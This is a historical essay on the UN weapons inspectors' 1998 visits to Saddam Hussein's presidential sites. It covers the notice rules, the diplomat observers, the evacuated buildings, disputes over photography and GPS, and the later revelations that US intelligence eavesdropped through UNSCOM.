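Even with an agreed map, a host that knows when inspectors are coming can clear a building before they arrive. UNSCOM had learned this from the burning of documents in September 1997. The rules for presidential sites let the inspectors choose when to visit and required them to give hardly any notice. But Iraq had a month to prepare for the first visits, and the inspectors found mostly empty rooms.

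### How the Procedures divided the decisions

The rules on timing are in paragraphs 7 to 15 of the Procedures, which Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent to the Security Council. Suppose UNSCOM wanted to look inside a warehouse at the Tikrit site. The visit would come about like this:

1. Butler decides that the visit is necessary. The head of the IAEA has the same power, and neither needs anyone's approval.
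2. Butler chooses the experts to suit the task, and names the head of the team.
3. He sets the date and time and tells the Commissioner, Dhanapala.
4. Dhanapala picks at least two diplomats from those whom Annan has appointed.
5. At a moment of Butler's choosing, Dhanapala or his deputy tells Iraq that a team intends to work in a presidential site, and how many people it will include.
6. The head of the team may split it into smaller groups.

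The Commissioner therefore chose the diplomats and delivered the message, but he could not veto or postpone a visit. On these points, Albright was right to believe that Butler kept operational control.

Paragraph 15 set no minimum interval between notice and entry, and it required the Commissioner to state only the size of the team, not which of the eight sites it would visit. Iraq's foreign minister, Mohammed Said Al-Sahaf, seems to have understood it the same way. At a United Nations press conference on 28 April, he said that Iraq would receive notice of any later visit "for logistical reasons", but that the notice would not indicate locations. In theory, Butler could have had the notice delivered as the convoy approached the gate, which would have come close to a no-notice inspection.

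However, withholding the site's name was less useful for these visits than for ordinary inspections, where the team could be heading for any building in Iraq. Once Iraq heard that a visit would be to a presidential site, it could start clearing all eight, and a convoy on the long road to Basra would soon reveal its destination.

Al-Sahaf also cited the memorandum in saying that the Secretary-General would decide whether there would be another visit. Paragraph 13 of the Procedures gives that decision to UNSCOM and the IAEA. Perhaps Iraq did not feel bound by the Procedures, because the Council had asked Annan to complete them in consultation with the heads of those two bodies and its request did not mention Iraq.

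### One day of formal notice and a month of warning

Dhanapala delivered the formal notice on 25 March to Riyadh Al-Qaysi, a senior official at Iraq's foreign ministry, according to the Special Group's report, which Annan forwarded to the Council. Aziz immediately invited Dhanapala to discuss the arrangements. The inspectors entered the first site the next day.

By then the notice was a formality. Iraq had agreed to open the sites on 23 February, 31 days before the first entry. Annan then had to issue the Procedures and choose diplomats from governments' nominations. The inspectors gathered in Bahrain on 21 March for several days of training. The next day Butler said on American television that the first inspections would probably take place within ten days and that the whole round would take two weeks (RFE/RL, 1998). Iraq also knew when the inspectors would reach the most important site.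 Duelfer spoke to the Associated Press on 31 March, and *U.N. inspector says no material on weapons found in palaces* (Minnesota Daily, 1998) reported that surveys of the Republican Palace and Sijood would start the following day.

Duelfer's figure for the length of the warning has grown over time. In 1998 he put it at over a month, which is correct. He told a newspaper in 2002 that it was six weeks, and in *Canaries in the cooling tower* he made it two months. Six weeks is roughly right for the Republican Palace, counting from de Mistura's mapping mission in mid-February, but the dates do not support two months.

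Most of the delay came from the UN inventing a procedure, not from paragraph 15, and the UN would not have needed to write the rules again for a second visit. However, some delay was unavoidable once Iraq had refused access and the UN had chosen to negotiate. Aziz had declared the sites closed in December, more than three months before the first inspection. Any host that can turn a refusal into a negotiation gains time, even if the eventual agreement requires little notice.

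Al Hyatt, a building in the Republican Palace compound, had apparently been the subject of a dispute between Iraq and UNSCOM in September 1997. According to the mapping mission's report, which Annan sent to the Council, Iraq specifically asked the team to survey the building inside and out. The team visited it extensively and photographed the interior. This was a real change in Iraq's behavior, but a visit by invitation five months later could reveal little about what the building had contained in September.

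### Seven days and about 1,000 buildings

UNSCOM numbered its missions, and this one was UNSCOM 243. The Special Group's report gives the timetable:

| Date | Site | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 March | Radwaniyah | South and south-east on the first day, north on the second |
| 28 March | Tikrit | Over three hours by road; finished the same day |
| 29 March | Mosul, then Jabal Makhul | Rain at Mosul; about three hours at Jabal Makhul |
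| 30 March | Tharthar and Basra | Most of the group at Tharthar; 21 experts and three diplomats at Basra, over six hours by road |
| 31 March | No new site | Report writing, boundary checks, and return visits to Mosul and Jabal Makhul |
| 1–2 April | Republican Palace and Sijood | Both in Baghdad |

UNSCOM had wanted to fly people from Mosul to Basra, but Iraq let the commission's planes use only the Habbaniya airbase. The group spent 3 April on reports and more boundary checks and left Iraq the next day.

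Counts of the inspectors vary. Duelfer reported about 71, but the Special Group's list of experts has 77 names. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UN Agreement Under Early Pressure* (1998) gives 50, while Leklem's *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'* (1998) gives 88 UNSCOM personnel. The counts may differ because of whether each source included the IAEA's 14 experts and the support staff.

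Duelfer organized the inspectors into three entry teams and assigned each team a sector of each site. Other groups handled sensors, security outside the buildings and coordination. About 25 UN vehicles traveled with 40 to 50 or more Iraqi ones, in convoys sometimes over a kilometre long. Inside the buildings, Iraqi officials often outnumbered inspectors by five to one or more, and inspectors sometimes asked them to wait outside so that the teams could work. Keys were sometimes missing, but the Iraqis were often willing to break down doors, even steel ones.

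The inspectors made what Duelfer called "brief visits" to approximately 1,000 buildings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Ends Visits to Presidential Sites in Iraq* reported that they had entered every one of the 1,058 structures that de Mistura had counted. How brief the visits were can be estimated with a few assumptions. Although the round lasted eight days, the teams entered new sites on only seven of them. Suppose that the three entry teams worked separately, that each took one building at a time, and that they had six working hours a day at the sites after travel and arguments. Then:

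- 7 days × 3 teams × 6 hours = 126 team-hours, or 7,560 minutes
- 7,560 minutes ÷ 1,058 buildings ≈ 7 minutes per building

Eight-hour days would raise the average to between nine and ten minutes. If each entry team had worked as two groups, the average would double. These figures include travel between buildings, so the time inside was shorter.

Figures for single sites give similar results. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists 90 structures at Jabal Makhul, where the visit lasted about three hours. Three teams would have had about six minutes per structure. Two teams would have had about four, which may be closer to the truth because the inspectors bound for Basra had already left. The count may be unreliable, since FAS also calls Jabal Makhul the largest compound, but the UN survey found that Radwaniyah was the largest. The Los Angeles Times' *Hussein's Palaces Brimming With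 Excess and Intrigue* gives 360 structures for Radwaniyah. Three teams working there for six hours on each of two days would also have had six minutes per structure.

The average covers buildings of very different sizes. Inspectors could look into a sentry post in a moment, but the main palace was vast, and every hour they spent there left less time for other buildings. Duelfer told the newspaper in 2002 that his team had surveyed "every inch" of the compounds, which is hard to reconcile with any of these numbers.

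In six or seven minutes, inspectors can see what a building is for, sketch its layout and notice unusual equipment, but they cannot go through a room full of files. Duelfer deliberately limited searches of documents and computers to spot checks, which would establish the inspectors' right to search such material.

In parts of the Republican Palace compound, Iraq admitted only four people: Duelfer, two other senior experts and Dhanapala. The Procedures left the number of experts to UNSCOM and the IAEA, so Iraq had no right under them to set this limit. Duelfer reported that Iraq had in some instances denied the inspectors rights that he had not considered essential for this mission, but he did not say whether this was one of those instances.

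### The empty buildings

The inspectors found no prohibited material. The buildings at the sites outside Baghdad were largely empty, with no documents or computers. In Baghdad, the inspectors found some documents and a few computers in government offices such as the Presidential Diwan, the President's administrative office. Most other buildings there were bare, including the area the Iraqis described as the President's own. Iraq had removed even the furniture from some buildings. Duelfer concluded that all the sites "had undergone extensive evacuation".

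Iraq said it had moved everything out because it expected air strikes. The fear was reasonable, given the forces the United States had assembled in the Gulf. At the United Nations briefing on his mapping mission, de Mistura said Iraq had rebuilt three or four of the buildings after they were destroyed in the Gulf War. American and British forces did bomb presidential compounds in December 1998.

But this explanation does not settle what Iraq had removed. A government that expects bombing will move its important papers to safety, including any about forbidden weapons. It has a genuine reason to clear the building whether or not it is hiding anything.

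It is also unclear when Iraq emptied the buildings. Iraqi officials told reporters that they had cleared many of them months earlier, when the dispute over the palaces intensified. If so, a surprise visit in early March would have found little more than the announced visit did. The mapping mission's report weakly suggests that the Republican Palace, at least, was still in use in mid-February. It mentions office buildings for the staff who ran the daily work of government but does not describe what was in the offices.

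Duelfer declined to speculate about the reason when reporters asked him on 3 April, but in 2002 he said that after so much notice "of course there wasn't a speck of paper anywhere". This overstated his findings, since in 1998 he had reported some documents in Baghdad. He also treated the UN's notice as the cause, though Iraq may have had another reason and may have acted before it received notice.

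### Aziz's claim that the visits proved Iraq right

Aziz called the result "a triumph for the truth over falsehood" and said the visit had verified Iraq's credibility. In remarks on Iraqi television on 21 April, quoted by Disarmament Diplomacy, he said people had claimed before the agreement that the sites were full of chemical and biological weapons. He said Iraq had therefore asked the inspectors to take samples of air, soil and water, "even leaves and grass", and to bring equipment that could detect underground stores. He said the result "was zero".

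Finding nothing is good evidence of absence only if the inspectors would probably have found something that was there. They were very unlikely to find weapons files even if Iraq had kept them in a palace, because it had a month to remove them. The rooms would then have looked the same as if the files had never been there. The visits therefore provided almost no evidence either way about the documents UNSCOM had most wanted to find.

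A weapons factory needs a suitable building and heavy equipment, and it may leave traces in the ground. The inspectors took soil samples, and at Jabal Makhul they examined underground works that Iraq said were for rainwater. An UNSCOM official told Leklem that the visits let inspectors judge whether the buildings could be used to make or store illicit weapons. After the visits it was harder to believe that the palaces contained large weapons plants, so Aziz had a fair point about the more dramatic accusations. UN officials replied that the inspections were preliminary and that they had not yet reached a conclusion about the sites' possible use. The samples were less useful for telling whether someone had stored sealed weapons there and then driven them away.

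Iraq drew a much broader conclusion, that the Council should now lift the sanctions. But the eight compounds were a very small part of Iraq, and finding them empty did not establish what had happened to older weapons, such as a missile warhead from 1990. In his report of 16 April, Butler wrote that where forbidden weapons had existed, UNSCOM had to verify that Iraq had destroyed them or given them up. At a United Nations briefing on 28 April, he said that Iraq had the necessary records in its archives and could end the matter by producing them.

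Butler had a new reason to doubt Iraq's word. In March 1998, apparently not at a presidential site, UNSCOM found Iraqi documents from 1993 about hiding and destroying records of the missile program. They contradicted Iraq's account that official concealment had ended in 1991 and that Hussein Kamel had continued some of it on his own. The discovery also shows that a search for documents could still succeed in Iraq that spring.

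Iraq objected to Duelfer's report and his conclusions. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 April 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998) drew attention to a *New York Times* article in which he had discussed his findings before the report reached the Council. Iraq then answered the report in observations dated 24 April, which its ambassador sent to Annan in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 April 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998).

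Al-Sahaf and Amer Rashid, the oil minister, argued in New York the next day that the memorandum's purpose was to find out whether the American and British accusations about the eight sites were true. They said the first visit had shown the accusations to be false and that, although another visit might be needed, the Special Group was not there to carry out normal disarmament work. But UNSCOM saw the palaces as sites it would have to monitor for years, like any others, so one visit could not settle the matter.

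Aziz may well have been right about the weapons. Duelfer (2010) wrote that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of weapons of mass destruction when American forces occupied Baghdad in April 2003. This does not settle what Iraq had in 1998, but it makes Aziz's denial more plausible than it seemed to many people at the time. Scott Ritter recalled in the 2002 Los Angeles Times article that the palace searches had rested partly on faulty intelligence. UNSCOM had heard of "Special Biological Activity" teams at the palaces, but these teams turned out to test Saddam Hussein's food and bed linen for poison. The visits still did not prove Iraq's case, since the buildings would probably have been empty whether or not Aziz was lying.

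### Duelfer's case for the visits

Duelfer agreed that the visits had not been a search. "We have no intention or expectation of finding prohibited materials," he told the Associated Press during the visits. In his report he claimed three benefits. The inspectors now had data to target later inspections. They understood the compounds better, which would remove some unfounded suspicions. And they had set a precedent by entering the sites and using their normal methods there.

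The second benefit was better knowledge of the sites, and it did not depend on later events. Before the visits, UNSCOM had known these places mainly from the air. Afterwards it knew the location and general purpose of most of the buildings and could stop worrying about some of them, which also helped Iraq.

The first benefit depended on later inspections. Butler wrote that the survey would give focus to later, "potentially no-notice" inspections. A team that already knows where the offices are can go straight to them instead of spending its first hour finding its way around while someone inside may be burning papers. But the evacuation made the survey less useful, because the inspectors had recorded bare rooms and could not see what normally went on in many of the buildings. Iraq also refused to call the visits a baseline survey, a term that implies later inspections to compare with the first.

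The first visits set a real but limited precedent. By April inspectors had entered all eight sites that Iraq had declared closed, but with a month's warning and without attempting a thorough search. Iraq had not yet accepted a team that arrived unannounced and opened the filing cabinets, and Duelfer expected disputes to return when UNSCOM tried this.

A surprise visit would also need diplomats. The Procedures required at least two on every team, and during the first round Iraq insisted on having one in each building inspectors entered. A United Nations spokesman said the 20 diplomats had flown to Iraq specifically for these visits, and they left with the inspectors on 4 April. If UNSCOM had to bring diplomats back before each inspection, their arrival could warn Iraq days before the Commissioner delivered notice.

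## The diplomats who accompanied the inspectors

Annan's Procedures admitted the diplomats to presidential sites "in the capacity of observers". They were to observe whether the memorandum was being carried out in good faith, and they could report on anything they thought relevant to that. This applied to both sides, so a diplomat could report an Iraqi official who kept a door locked or an inspector who was rude to the official.

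The diplomats could not stop or direct an inspection. If a diplomat at the Republican Palace had objected to the search of a cabinet, he could have complained to Dhanapala, the Commissioner. Dhanapala would have discussed the complaint with Butler or the head of the IAEA, and could have taken it to Annan if he thought that necessary. The inspectors could have kept searching in the meantime. A senior UN official stressed that the diplomats had no veto over the inspectors' plans, according to the news agency IPS's *UN Diplomats Heading for Baghdad* (1998).

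The diplomats had a different role from the inspectors, who examined the site and decided what to open, and from the minders, Iraqi officials who followed the inspectors on the government's behalf. The Procedures did not provide for an arbitrator to hear both sides and give a binding ruling. Under paragraph 17, if Iraq objected to entry into a particular building, "the team" had to consider the objection and decide what to do. That decision almost certainly belonged to the experts, because paragraph 8 describes the diplomats as accompanying the team, and Butler or the IAEA appointed the team's head. A diplomat might still have claimed a share in the decision, because the teams came out of the Special Group, to which the diplomats belonged.

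### From a Russian idea to the Procedures

The French government gave Butler its ideas about the presidential sites in Paris on 16 January 1998, according to *Chronology of French initiatives during the "presidential palaces" crisis* (1998). It later counted the mixed group of experts and diplomats among those ideas. In private, however, President Jacques Chirac credited Russia. On 30 January, two days after talking with Russia's foreign minister, he told Clinton about "a Russian idea" to add to UNSCOM a personal representative of each of the Council's five permanent members, according to the declassified White House record *Telcon with French President Chirac* (1998). He said this would not really change anything, but would give Saddam Hussein "a small exit door".

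Clinton replied that he didn't care if the inspectors came from Micronesia, as long as they were professional and not political. He was more concerned about what they would be allowed to see.

Bertrand Dufourcq, the senior official at the French foreign ministry, took the French ideas to Baghdad on 3 February. In three days he met Aziz three times and Saddam Hussein once. He consulted the Russian envoy, who, according to *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, was also trying to agree special procedures for the eight sites.

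The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Leader Seeks Way Out of Iraq Crisis* reported that Iraq's insistence on making the inspectors subordinate to the diplomats was holding up a compromise. Iraq's demand would have let the diplomats decide which rooms the inspectors could enter.

By 19 February, when Annan left for Baghdad, Clinton had agreed to let diplomats accompany the inspectors as long as the inspectors kept operational control. In the White House's *Telcon with President Jacques Chirac of France* (1998), he told Chirac that on this condition they could put "a political arm around it to make it polite". Chirac wanted tact in the residences because Saddam Hussein was sensitive about his security and dignity. Clinton doubted the security argument, since experts on chemical and biological weapons would hardly know how to plan an attack on a palace.

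Clinton was still uneasy after the signing. The White House's *Telcon with President Chirac of France* (1998) records that on 23 February he wanted a Commissioner with recognized technical expertise, to keep the visits from becoming a political inquiry. Annan chose Dhanapala, a diplomat, but the Procedures met Clinton's main condition. The memorandum had mentioned senior diplomats without defining their powers. Butler and Dhanapala worked out the details together, which may explain why the diplomats ended up as observers.

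### Who the observers were

*Observers Named for Iraqi Presidential Site Teams* (Aita, 1998) reports that Dhanapala invited about 60 governments to nominate senior diplomats, preferably people already in Baghdad or the region, and that 28 replied. The final group had 20 members, each from a different country. It included all five permanent members of the Council, in line with the Russian idea, and added fifteen other countries. Iraq, which had tried to expel UNSCOM's Americans a few months before, now received the American ambassador Ryan Crocker as an observer. Duelfer, who led the experts, was also American.

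Few of the observers lived nearby. Aita gives the postings of seventeen who served. Two worked in Baghdad, for Hungary and Romania, and nine lived in Europe or the United States. The United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998) reported that eighteen diplomats arrived on 24 March and would receive a briefing on their functions before they started. The first visit was on 26 March.

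The United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing* (1998) reported 71 inspectors at Radwaniyah, which is one diplomat for every three or four inspectors. Dhanapala spread the diplomats among the three entry teams, the group outside the buildings, the specialists and the helicopter. One diplomat returned to Jabal Makhul on 31 March with experts who wanted to examine the heating and cooling system.

Portugal's ambassador, Antonio Monteiro, flew over Radwaniyah, and the helicopter landed inside the site so that he could consult Dhanapala. Iraq allowed this only once. When Dhanapala flew to Basra, Iraq refused to let him land there, citing national dignity, so he landed just outside and went the rest of the way by car.

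### Dhanapala's account and Duelfer's

In the report that Annan forwarded to the Council, Dhanapala wrote that relations between the experts and the Iraqis were correct and that both sides showed restraint. Cultural differences and miscommunication caused a few misunderstandings, and the diplomats went a little beyond observing by often helping to settle them. They also listened to Iraqi remarks and once, at Iraq's request, attended a briefing by the oil minister.

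Dhanapala did not describe any of the misunderstandings that the diplomats settled, so it is hard to know how serious they were. He said the inspections were also calm because many of the experts and Iraqis had worked together for years and respected each other, and because junior officials who hesitated received orders from their superiors.

Duelfer, whose report formed an appendix to Dhanapala's, agreed that the diplomats' presence had worked out "generally well". But he said that in limited circumstances some of them had argued with the experts and supported Iraq's views. At times he thought Iraq was raising spurious issues with the diplomats to put the experts on the defensive. He feared that the experts might then raise complaints of their own, leading to "a damaging tit-for-tat situation". The problem faded as the visits went on, though he expected it to return with surprise inspections.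 He did not name the diplomats or describe the arguments.

The two accounts are compatible. Helping to settle a misunderstanding could easily look like interference to an inspector who had to wait while an ambassador discussed it. Each man was also describing his own half of the group, and Duelfer disliked the whole arrangement. In the oral history *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Duelfer and Sutterlin, 2000), he recalled that Annan had used the word "cowboys" about UNSCOM when briefing the Council on his trip. Duelfer wrote a letter of resignation but stayed.

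According to Duelfer, inspectors called the diplomats the "dignity brigade", and he himself called the trip a circus. But in the oral history he compared it to an Outward Bound adventure course and said the diplomats had rather enjoyed it. By then his main complaint was about Annan's involvement, and he did not repeat the charge that the diplomats had taken Iraq's side.

### The overflight dispute

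UNSCOM wanted to photograph the sites from a helicopter to check ground inspectors' reports on the position and structure of buildings. Iraq refused, citing national security. Duelfer said he would not continue the inspection without the photographs. The Iraqis took the matter to Annan's representatives and then to Annan himself, instead of discussing it with Duelfer. Annan supported UNSCOM, and Iraq gave way.

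Dhanapala's account does not mention Annan's role. He described negotiations at Radwaniyah, where Duelfer cited UNSCOM's rights under the Council's resolutions and Iraq finally agreed to general aerial photography for a reasonable time. The argument resumed in Baghdad, where Iraq objected to flights over populated areas and asked why UNSCOM needed a helicopter when it already had pictures from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew missions for it. On the second day of the visit to the Republican Palace, a helicopter flew over the site for 45 minutes with two diplomats on board. Iraq said the flight did not set a precedent. Duelfer gave no date for the appeal to Annan, so it could have concerned either argument.

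UNSCOM got its photographs, apparently with little delay, but Duelfer warned that the episode might reflect "a fundamental change in the relationship" between Iraq and UNSCOM. Iraqi officials had less reason to settle a demand with the chief inspector if they could take it to someone else. Even a failed appeal might be worth making if it gained time, since a short delay could ruin a real search.

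In the oral history, Duelfer described this as part of a longer decline in UNSCOM's standing. He said the Council had placed UNSCOM above Iraq in 1991, but Iraq gradually made itself an equal party, until both were pleading their cases before the Council or the Secretary-General. He also said that Annan's predecessor would not touch Iraq "with a ten-foot pole", and that this had helped UNSCOM.

The diplomats were not the main cause of this change. Aziz had negotiated with Annan directly in February, and Annan had since appointed an envoy in Baghdad, Prakash Shah. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Transformation in Iraq-UN Relations* (1998), Shah was to give special attention to any crisis in which UN headquarters might help. Iraq could have appealed to Annan even if no diplomat had visited the sites. Still, the Procedures made an appeal easier, since Annan's appointee was at the sites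 and had a written right to report to him.

Such a channel has some merit. Before February, a refusal that Butler could not overcome went to the Security Council, and the last series of refusals had nearly ended in air strikes. This refusal ended with a flight because Annan backed the inspectors, though the Procedures did not oblige him to do so.

### A diplomat in every building

The Procedures required at least two diplomats for the whole team, however many groups it split into, so they gave Iraq no basis for insisting on a diplomat in every building.

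Duelfer went along with Iraq's demand because he had plenty of diplomats and the visit was not a surprise, but he recorded that this did not bind future missions. Dhanapala had in any case tried to send a diplomat with every group, and when transport problems left one without, he corrected this as soon as he learned of it. The practice therefore matched Iraq's demand almost exactly, and Iraq could cite it as a precedent the next time, as it was already citing the 1996 modalities.

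Under Iraq's rule, inspectors could search only as many buildings at once as they had diplomats. If a surprise team came to Jabal Makhul with the minimum of two diplomats, it could search only two of the site's structures at a time, out of about 90 by the FAS count. At half an hour per structure, the search would take more than 22 hours, and at the start Iraqi staff would have the other 88 or so structures to themselves.

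Without that rule, the diplomats need not have ruined the surprise. Two of them already lived in Baghdad, which was the number the Procedures required. Dhanapala could have called them on the morning of a visit, so Iraq would not have noticed diplomats arriving at the airport. This would have worked only if both were free and discreet, and if their governments were willing to annoy Iraq. The UN could also have kept a few observers in the region. Surprise mattered to Butler, who said in March, according to RFE/RL, that telegraphing an inspection "could defeat the purpose".

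### The Iraqi minders

Duelfer wrote that the diplomats mostly did not interfere, though UNSCOM's planners had the extra job of looking after them. He said the "extraordinary large numbers" of Iraqi minders did slow the inspectors down. He reported at least five Iraqis to each inspector, a ratio at which a group of six would have entered a villa with at least 30 Iraqis. The Procedures set no limit on the size of Iraq's party.

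Dhanapala's complaint was milder. Although 20 observers were present, he called entry to some buildings "inconvenient" because there were too many Iraqi representatives.

Minders could also learn a good deal about how the inspectors worked. Duelfer told Sutterlin that on other inspections, when a new inspector got lost, an Iraqi minder would sometimes give him directions to his destination, which the minder was not supposed to know.

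Duelfer did, however, praise the Iraqi oil minister and the President's secretary for their constructive presence. Aziz came to every site but avoided UNSCOM's staff.

### Whether the observers were worth having

Supporters of the arrangement expected the diplomats to reassure Iraq. The diplomats probably helped, since Aziz had told Butler in December that no special arrangement could open the presidential sites, but in February he accepted one that included them. Their effect is hard to isolate, however, because Iraq also cooperated with an inspection that did not require diplomats. From 6 to 9 March, Scott Ritter, whom Iraq had accused of spying, led an inspection of sites that Iraq had declared sensitive. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), Iraq opened all the sites, including the Ministry of Defence, to an enlarged team. Aziz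 called the team's conduct professional and correct.

Iraq seems to have become more cooperative everywhere after it signed the memorandum. The diplomats may have mattered mainly as Chirac's way of letting Iraq reverse its position without appearing to surrender to UNSCOM. Naming them would have served that purpose almost as well as sending them into every building.

During the visits, Iraq continued to express serious concern about the confidentiality of the information the inspectors were gathering. The diplomats could do little about this because they could observe only the inspectors' behavior.

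The visits were polite, which is some evidence that observers restrained both sides, but Ritter's inspection had been polite too. Judging by Duelfer's report, an audience can also encourage complaints, since it gave Iraqi officials someone new to persuade. Too much restraint can also hinder an inspection. Dhanapala noted that the experts had by and large respected Iraq's sensitivity about its leaders' offices and living quarters. This did little harm during a survey of mostly empty buildings, but a team looking for hidden files might need to be less considerate.

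The best argument for the diplomats is that they could serve as witnesses. Two came from countries that had been preparing to bomb Iraq and others from countries that had opposed the bombing, so they were not neutral as individuals, but the mixture was useful. Duelfer told Sutterlin that if Iraq blocked an inspection and kept "a shred of ambiguity" about what it was hiding, its friends on the Council found Iraq easier to believe. If a Russian or French diplomat had watched Iraqis burn files in the courtyard, his government would have had more trouble dismissing UNSCOM's account.

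That might not have changed any votes. UNSCOM already had film of Iraqis burning documents in September 1997, and five members still abstained when the Council voted on a threat of sanctions the following month. A diplomat lacked the training to say whether a piece of equipment was suspicious, but he could confirm that Iraq had refused to open a door or kept the inspectors waiting. During the visits of 1998, the worst thing the diplomats reported about Iraq's handling of documents was a delay in producing one file at Sijood.

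## What inspectors could record, and the fear of spying

The diplomats could watch an inspector take a photograph, but neither they nor Iraq could control who saw it later. The Procedures that Annan issued in March 1998 put no limit on what inspectors could record and contained no rule about how they should store their data or whom they could show it to.

Paragraph 16 gave the Special Group the rights that inspectors already had elsewhere in Iraq. Those rights came from the Council's resolutions, from letters about UNSCOM's legal status that the UN and Iraq exchanged in May 1991, and from the monitoring plans that the Council approved that October. Under paragraph 17, inspectors had to listen to Iraqi objections only about entering a building, and they then decided what to do. They were also to behave in a manner "consonant with the nature of the site", as long as this did not impede their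 work. The Procedures gave Iraqi officials no basis for objecting to an inspector's sketches.

### Bargains on the spot

Iraq objected to much of the recording all the same. In the Special Group's report, which Annan forwarded to the Council, Dhanapala wrote that Iraqi officials raised national security at the start of the visits and regularly afterwards. UNSCOM replied that its authority came from the Council's resolutions and that the Procedures did not exclude any of the activities in dispute. UNSCOM was right about the text, but it had eight sites to visit in about a week, so the two sides improvised:

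| What inspectors wanted | What Iraq objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs | General photography of a site, as distinct from pictures of a specific situation | UNSCOM got its pictures after the appeal to Annan; Iraq agreed to a second flight at Mosul because rain had spoiled the first |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Its use at Radwaniyah | A compromise for the first visits only; no trouble at Tikrit |
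| Sketches of buildings | Detailed drawings | Settled at Radwaniyah; Dhanapala did not record the terms |
| Soil samples | At Tikrit, photographs of the spot where inspectors had taken a sample | Sampling went ahead, and the two sides agreed on how to handle the photographs |
| Documents | Unlimited access to state papers | A random check at the Republican Palace; a delay over one file at Sijood |
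| Computers | Any examination | Spot checks at the Republican Palace, with Iraqi help |
| Living quarters | Entry to the leaders' rooms, and to the homes of palace staff | Inspectors mostly respected Iraq's wishes about the leaders; officials quickly settled the disputes about staff |

Iraqi officials also objected to some of the inspectors' questions, which they thought had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

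UNSCOM said that the GPS compromise set no precedent, because it regarded GPS as standard equipment. Iraq said that the flight over the Republican Palace set no precedent either. Dhanapala wrote that it was not clear whether any of the arrangements would apply to later visits.

Documents and computers are the most revealing items in the table, but they caused little trouble because Iraq had removed nearly all of them beforehand and UNSCOM had limited itself to spot checks. They might have caused much more if the offices had still held their files.

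Iraq's objection to GPS is odd, because in February it had let de Mistura's surveyors use both GPS and cameras. But they mostly measured the outer walls, while the inspectors were recording individual buildings. De Mistura also reported to Annan, whom Iraq trusted more than UNSCOM, so Iraq may have cared more about who would keep the records than about what the visitors recorded.

### Why Iraq said it was worried

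Aziz had explained this fear in December 1997, when he refused to give Butler a map because it might help the United States bomb the sites. According to the United Nations letter on those talks, he offered to supply one if the President of the Security Council guaranteed in writing that the bombing would never take place. The Council's President was unlikely to be able to give that guarantee, because he had no control over American military action.

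Aziz also said that everybody, including the diplomats in Baghdad, knew where the sites were. This weakened his argument, since bombers could find the palaces without an inspector's map. In January he again withheld the map for fear of bombing, but he described in general terms the location and extent of the eight sites, according to the United Nations letter on those talks.

The fear of spying makes more sense for what was inside the buildings. American aircraft could already photograph the compounds, as Iraq pointed out when it objected to the helicopter, but aerial photographs may not show who works in a building. Someone planning an attack could use Duelfer's survey to tell a communications centre from a guesthouse. By this reasoning, the inspectors' sketches and notes threatened Iraq more than the helicopter did, yet Duelfer called the flights the most contentious issue of the mission.

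Iraq had long made a similar complaint about the U-2 spy plane. In January Aziz told Butler that an American aircraft with an American pilot served American purposes. Butler replied that it flew as an UNSCOM aircraft on tasks that UNSCOM set, but this did not address who else might see the film. Butler was also arranging to use a Russian plane and expected that France might offer one, but Aziz wanted these to replace the U-2, not to join it.

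When Iraqi officials asked about confidentiality during the palace visits, the experts answered that the information was totally safe in UNSCOM's hands, but Iraq had no way to check this.

### What came out in 1999

The assurance soon looked doubtful. On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. Gellman's article in the *Post*, reprinted as *UNSCOM colluded with US*, cited confidants of Annan. They said Annan had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped collect intelligence by eavesdropping, and that the United States had used this intelligence to try to undermine the Iraqi regime.

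Annan objected the same day to what these "so-called confidants" had said about his state of mind, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). His spokesman told reporters that supervising UNSCOM's operations was the Security Council's job, not Annan's, according to a United Nations summary of the briefing. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's more direct response: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!"

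Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence about Iraq from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspections. The officials denied that the United States and UNSCOM had worked together to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security units as part of an effort to overthrow him.

Behind this careful wording was a real operation called Shake the Tree, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. Staff used commercial scanners to pick up the short-range radios that Iraqis used when hiding things from inspectors. Many of the people on those radios also belonged to Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so a search for hidden weapons would also pick up information about his security. One American official called this "a kind of windfall".

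In March a more damaging account appeared. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, described a second eavesdropping operation, which the United States had concealed from UNSCOM itself. He based it on interviews with American government employees and on documents about the classified operation. It worked as follows:

1. From 1993 UNSCOM had video cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, eventually at more than 300 places. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes.
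2. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.
3. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations and placed some of them near important Iraqi military links.
4. The antennas intercepted microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their forces. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting these narrow beams, which run from one hilltop to the next.

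Most of the intercepts had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps. An American official said that Washington wanted its own access to Iraqi communications and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating.

Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM when the relays went up, did not believe the story. He told Gellman that Iraqi agents were taking the stations apart all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong. Butler told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Ekéus's objection is serious, but the account gives dates, places and methods, and spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat earlier categorical denials. The account depends on unnamed officials, but it is probably right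 in outline.

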